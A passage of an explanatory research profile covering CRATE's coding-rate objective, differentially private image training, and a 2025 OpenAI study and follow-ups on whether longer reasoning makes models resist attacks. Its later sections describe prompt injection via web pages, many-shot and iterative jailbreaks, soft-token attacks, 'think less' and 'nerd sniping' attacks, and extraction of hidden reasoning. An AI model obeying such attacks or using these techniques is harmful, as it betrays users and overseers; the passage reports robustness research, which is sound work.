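Compression requires smaller values of $\lambda$. A step that reduces the first part makes $\lambda$ smaller, but a step that reduces only the second part makes it larger because of the minus sign. CRATE's attention step comes from the second part alone. The original derivation includes a factor that shrinks the tokens and accounts for the first part, but the finished layer omits it. When Hu and colleagues stacked 12 such attention steps with random subspaces, the term that should have fallen rose at every layer.

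Complete CRATE networks did better. Before training, the full objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sparsifying step does some of the compressing. As training went on, however, the objective got worse at almost every layer. This seems to conflict with the CRATE team's finding, but that team tracked compression and sparsity separately on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues combined them with the expansion term $R(Z)$ on the smaller CIFAR datasets.

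Hu and colleagues also trained several versions on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention step as derived | 76.87% |
| Sign reversed, so that the step does compress | 81.52% |
| CRATE as released, with a freely learned output matrix | 86.67% |

Reversing the sign helped a good deal, which supports the idea that compression is useful. But the most accurate version includes an extra matrix that doesn't come from the derivation. The objective also predicted how well 32 CRATE-type networks of the same width would do on new images. Its rank correlation was 0.445, slightly higher than the 0.415 of the best of 22 other measures. Adding the objective to the training loss raised the released version's accuracy by only 0.12 points.

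The objective therefore looks like a useful guide to design, but "fully interpretable" is too strong. We can know the formula behind a layer without knowing what the layer does after several approximations and training that doesn't use the formula.

ToST avoids this flaw because its attention step follows the gradient of its bound without dropping a term. Wu and colleagues found that compression mostly improved from layer to layer. Deriving networks from coding rates remains an active but specialised line of research. Examples include *PRISM* (2026), which separates signal from noise, and *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026), which uses only attention steps and is trained without labels. The book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents rate reduction as a general principle, while other researchers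 are testing its limits, as in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026).

### Private training at Meta

At Meta, Yu worked with Kamalika Chaudhuri and Chuan Guo on *differential privacy*, a guarantee about the training procedure that holds whatever the layers learn. Models can memorise personal details from their training data and later reveal them. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the result. A training algorithm $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

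$$P(A(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(A(D')\in S)+\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the *privacy budget* (unrelated to the storage error above), and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The standard method changes each training step in two ways. It first computes a separate gradient for every example and *clips* any that is longer than a limit $C$, shortening it to that length so that no single example can change the model too much. It then adds random noise, in proportion to $C$, to the sum of the gradients to hide each example's remaining influence. Every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Larger batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples.

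*ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) trained an image model this way on about 233 million pictures from LAION, a collection of web images. Many popular training methods compare images with each other, which makes it hard to isolate one example's gradient. The team therefore used a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of an image and learns to fill it in. They started from a model trained on computer-generated textures, which contain no private data.

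They called their privacy budget of 8 strict, but it is fairly loose as a worst-case guarantee, because one person's picture could in principle make some outcome about 3,000 ($e^8$) times more likely. The protection is probably much better in practice. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* that models with budgets as high as 100 can still resist known privacy attacks.

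To test ViP, the team froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its representations of ImageNet pictures. The classifier reached 55.7% accuracy, close to the 56.5% of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Training on the textures alone had given 49.8%, so private training on real pictures added about six points. The classifier itself was trained without privacy, so the privacy guarantee covers the LAION pictures but not the ImageNet ones. When the team protected both datasets, accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier private model without pre-training.

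ViP's successor, DP-Cap, learns to write captions. Tom Sander and Yu are joint first authors. A caption summarises what matters in a picture, so the model can learn more from each example under the same privacy budget. Captioning also worked with batches of 1.3 million examples, which reduced the effective noise almost tenfold compared with ViP. For the comparison below, Sander and colleagues retrained ViP on DP-Cap's deduplicated set of pictures.

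| Model | Private training data | Budget | ImageNet accuracy | Same method without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP, retrained | 233 million pictures | 8 | 56.5% | 62.5% |
| DP-Cap, Base | 233 million pictures with captions | 8 | 63.4% | 77.5% |

Adding privacy lowered the captioning method's score by 14.1 points and the masked autoencoder's by only 6.0, but DP-Cap still scored higher than the masked autoencoder did with or without privacy. The 65.8% that Sander and colleagues report as their main result comes from a larger model, so it isn't fairly comparable to the 77.5%.

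Private training lowers accuracy more when labels are scarce. With ten labelled pictures per class, DP-Cap reached 31.8% and its non-private counterpart 57.9%. Tightening the privacy budget from 8 to 1 lowered DP-Cap's score to 19.9%, and using only 1% of the data with the budget still at 8 lowered it to 8.1%. Private training on this scale also takes a lot of computation. The largest model would have taken about 61 days on 128 graphics processors with a simple implementation, and the team's improvements cut that to 13 days.

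## What did the OpenAI study he co-authored find, and has it held up?

In a January 2025 OpenAI study, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether a model becomes harder to attack when it reasons longer before answering, even if nobody has trained it against those attacks or told it what kind to expect. Developers can change the reasoning time of a finished model, whereas adversarial training and private training shape a model before anyone uses it.

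Researchers had good reason to try a new approach. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking proposed defences, said in a 2024 talk that the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". Making language models larger hadn't reliably made them harder to attack. Adversarial training, including TRADES, usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, whereas longer reasoning generally tends to improve its answers.

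The paper has no statement of who did what, so Yu's own share of the work is unknown.

### How the study worked

The team tested o1-preview, o1-mini and o1-v, a version of o1 that can process images. They varied how much reasoning they asked the models to do and, in most experiments, how much effort the attacker made, for example by lengthening the hostile text or allowing more attempts. They then measured how often the attacks succeeded for each combination.

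| Task | What counted as a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication and harder mathematics problems | The model answers 42, the correct answer plus 1, or 7 times the correct answer |
| Following clear rules from OpenAI's specification | The model breaks the rule |
| Answering a question from a web page | The model outputs a word that the attacker chose |
| Refusing requests for harmful help | The model gives the help |
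| Classifying images | The model gives the wrong label |

In the arithmetic tasks used to test safety, the attacker controlled a marked section of the prompt that the model was told to ignore. This setup is a simple stand-in for an AI agent that has to read an untrusted web page without following any instructions in it. Each problem also had one right answer, so it was clear whether an attack worked.

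The attacks ranged from crude to very powerful. A *many-shot* attack fills the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. In another attack, a second AI model was told how each of its attempts had failed and tried again, up to 25 times. A *soft-token* attack replaces words with lists of numbers that the attacker optimises directly. This requires access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI's customers don't have, but it gives an idea of the worst case.

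### Results on text

In the mathematics tasks, attackers succeeded more often with more effort. But at any fixed level of many-shot effort, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

In some cases, attacks succeeded more often as the model got more time to reason, then less often as that time increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little time to reason couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction even when it was fooled, because multiplying an answer by seven takes some computation.

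Soft-token attacks were harder to resist. Without restrictions, they soon succeeded almost every time, partly because the optimisation made the soft tokens over a thousand times larger than the numbers that represent ordinary words. When the team limited the tokens' size, longer reasoning helped the model resist in nearly every task, but attacks with enough soft tokens still often succeeded at the highest reasoning levels tested.

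Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get forbidden content about sex, crime, extremism or self-harm, and stopped when they had 20 working prompts for each level. The team then tried each prompt on the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred attacks per level.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
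|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning usefully increased the work an attacker had to do, roughly doubling it, but about one attempt in 23 still succeeded at the highest level. The differences between neighbouring levels may be due to chance. With 80 attacks, each percentage has a margin of error of around nine or ten points, so levels 3, 4 and 5 are indistinguishable on transferred attacks.

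### Results on images

The main image test used Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Each colour value could change by up to 16/255, twice the limit in the main TRADES experiments. Those researchers hadn't designed the images to fool o1-v, so this was a fairly weak test of it.

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved accuracy on the altered photographs, the originals and a separate set of naturally confusing images. However, the gain on the altered photographs was small. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate against o1-v fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

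### Where longer reasoning didn't help

Longer reasoning did little when the second AI model tried to obtain harmful help, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity in the task. Much of the information requested has both harmless and harmful uses, and the attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. The model under attack then gave a general answer that might not break OpenAI's policy, but the automatic grader still counted it as a successful attack.

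Yu and his co-authors compared the problem to a legal system. A developer's written policy is the law, and the model is a judge who applies it to each case. More time to think can make the judge more reliable, but it can't fix a law that is vague or has loopholes, so the study focused on cases where the law was clear.

The analogy also shows that reasoning can help only if the model can tell instructions from data, a suitable policy exists, and the model knows that policy. The study addressed only the step after these, applying a known policy to an unfamiliar case. Writing the policy may be the harder part for a company with a real product.

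The team also found two weaknesses specific to reasoning models:

- **Too little reasoning.** A "think less" attack persuades the model to cut its reasoning short, which makes it easier to fool. It worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. A developer can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The team thinks that the model was stuck in unproductive loops, and warned that attackers could cause this deliberately, which they called "nerd sniping".

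The second finding is consistent with the main result because it compares cases within a single setting, while the main result compares different settings. It doesn't prove that long reasoning caused the failures, because an unusually confusing attack could make a model both reason longer and get the answer wrong.

### Is this progress on safety?

In 2024, Richard Ren and others warned against "safetywashing", which means presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. The OpenAI study is clearly open to this criticism because longer reasoning makes a model better at many things. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledged this and gave two replies. The first was that Ren's group had found that models trained with more computation tended to do worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules), so a more capable model isn't automatically more robust.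 The second was that a developer can have a model reason for longer when the stakes are high.

The first reply is good but limited. It suggests that reasoning affects robustness differently from model size, which was worth finding out. But companies were already going to make their models reason for longer for commercial reasons, so the study is more convincing as evidence that longer reasoning has the side benefit of improving robustness than as a separate safety method.

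### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI keeps o1's reasoning hidden and released few details of how its team varied the amount of reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Tong Wu of Princeton (not the Wu of the ToST paper), Xiang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used *budget forcing*, which makes a model answer when it reaches a set number of reasoning tokens and prompts it to continue if it stops sooner. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

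The main result held up. One of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. It also protected a secret in its instructions more often, rising from around 60% of the time to 80%, which the OpenAI study hadn't tested. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, as in the OpenAI study. In the first two tests, the prompts told the models what to protect or ignore, so the models had a clear rule to reason about.

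The picture reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. A model called R1-Qwen-14B kept planted instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Their explanation is simple. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is

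$$P(\text{leak})\ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at exactly one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Leaking a secret or giving dangerous instructions in visible reasoning is harmful whatever the final answer is. But a model may mention a planted instruction only to reject it. In one example from the OpenAI study, the model wrote that the text seemed intended to make it answer 42, explained why it should ignore this, and gave the correct product. The measure behind the fall from 90% to 20% would count that response as a failure, so the fall overstates the danger from planted instructions.

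Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Some models can use outside tools while they reason, so an attack can do damage before the model gives a final answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, the model Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in about 87% with a budget of 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because the models had no real tools. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public contest, they got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

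### Why reasoning helped less with images

McDonald and colleagues proposed that the image results were weak because an attack on an image can leave a model unable to interpret it before the reasoning starts. In their account, reasoning can help a model follow a rule only if the model can still interpret the image. They predicted that extra computation would help most when training had prepared the model for the kind of input it receives.

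In one example, they gave three image models an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the subject from each model's description. The model without adversarial training described a person swimming. Claude answered "seashore", and more reasoning didn't change that. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

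They also tested the same three models on all 200 Attack-Bard photographs, with and without a written reasoning step. Each question had 30 possible answers.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gains increase with adversarial training, as predicted, but they differ by only a few photographs. McDonald and colleagues count LLaVA's 6.5-point gain as statistically insignificant because they set a strict threshold of 1%. The gain would have passed the more common 5% threshold.

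A harder test gave clearer results. The attacker could see the model's parameters and adjust the image step by step, and the defence was to repeat an instruction telling the model to trust a written description over the picture. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed to break the heavily trained model from about 25 to 63, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. Repeating an instruction is a very loose version of "more reasoning", but the team found the same pattern in a model that reasons at length. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens brought significant gains only after the team had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images.

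Zaremba and colleagues had presented reasoning as a way to avoid having to predict attacks. At least for images, reasoning seems to work best when added to adversarial training.

### Results from 2026

Newer studies show that reasoning can help a lot when a model's main problem is failing to notice something. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through long texts, so that the model had to work out the aim. With texts of 64,000 tokens, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b avoided giving the harmful help in 12% of cases at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high.

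This differs from the flat results for harmful requests in the two 2025 studies, probably because these requests were plainly harmful once the model had put them together. A smaller version of the model, tested on texts of 16,000 tokens, failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Even so, more than a third of the larger model's responses at 64,000 tokens were unsafe at high effort.

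In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents handle pressure that falls short of an attack. They built online shops that promote certain products, as real ones do, and asked agents to buy the product that best met a customer's request. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, chose correctly in 51.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. The older GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort and then levelled off.

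In a much larger shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort was right 90% of the time when the shop promoted nothing. When the shop promoted products, the model failed in all 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product, although the best one was further down. More reasoning doesn't help much if the model never looks for the evidence it needs.

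Longer reasoning also does little to stop an attacker trained against the model. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an AI attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model related to Sol, succeeded on 19.4% of first attempts when Terra used low reasoning effort and 17.6% when it used high effort.

OpenAI now relies heavily on adversarial training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI attacker with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the later stages of training a major model, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Four of the 2025 study's authors worked on this project, but Yu is not listed. The team compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, an older model trained without such a strong attacker, with both running at high reasoning effort. When hostile text imitated the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.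 The two models differ in other ways, but high reasoning effort clearly wasn't enough to protect GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

Yu did co-author the March 2026 paper on conflicting instructions, which also uses adversarial training. Guo and colleagues generated new attacks as they trained GPT-5-Mini. The model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of general ability.
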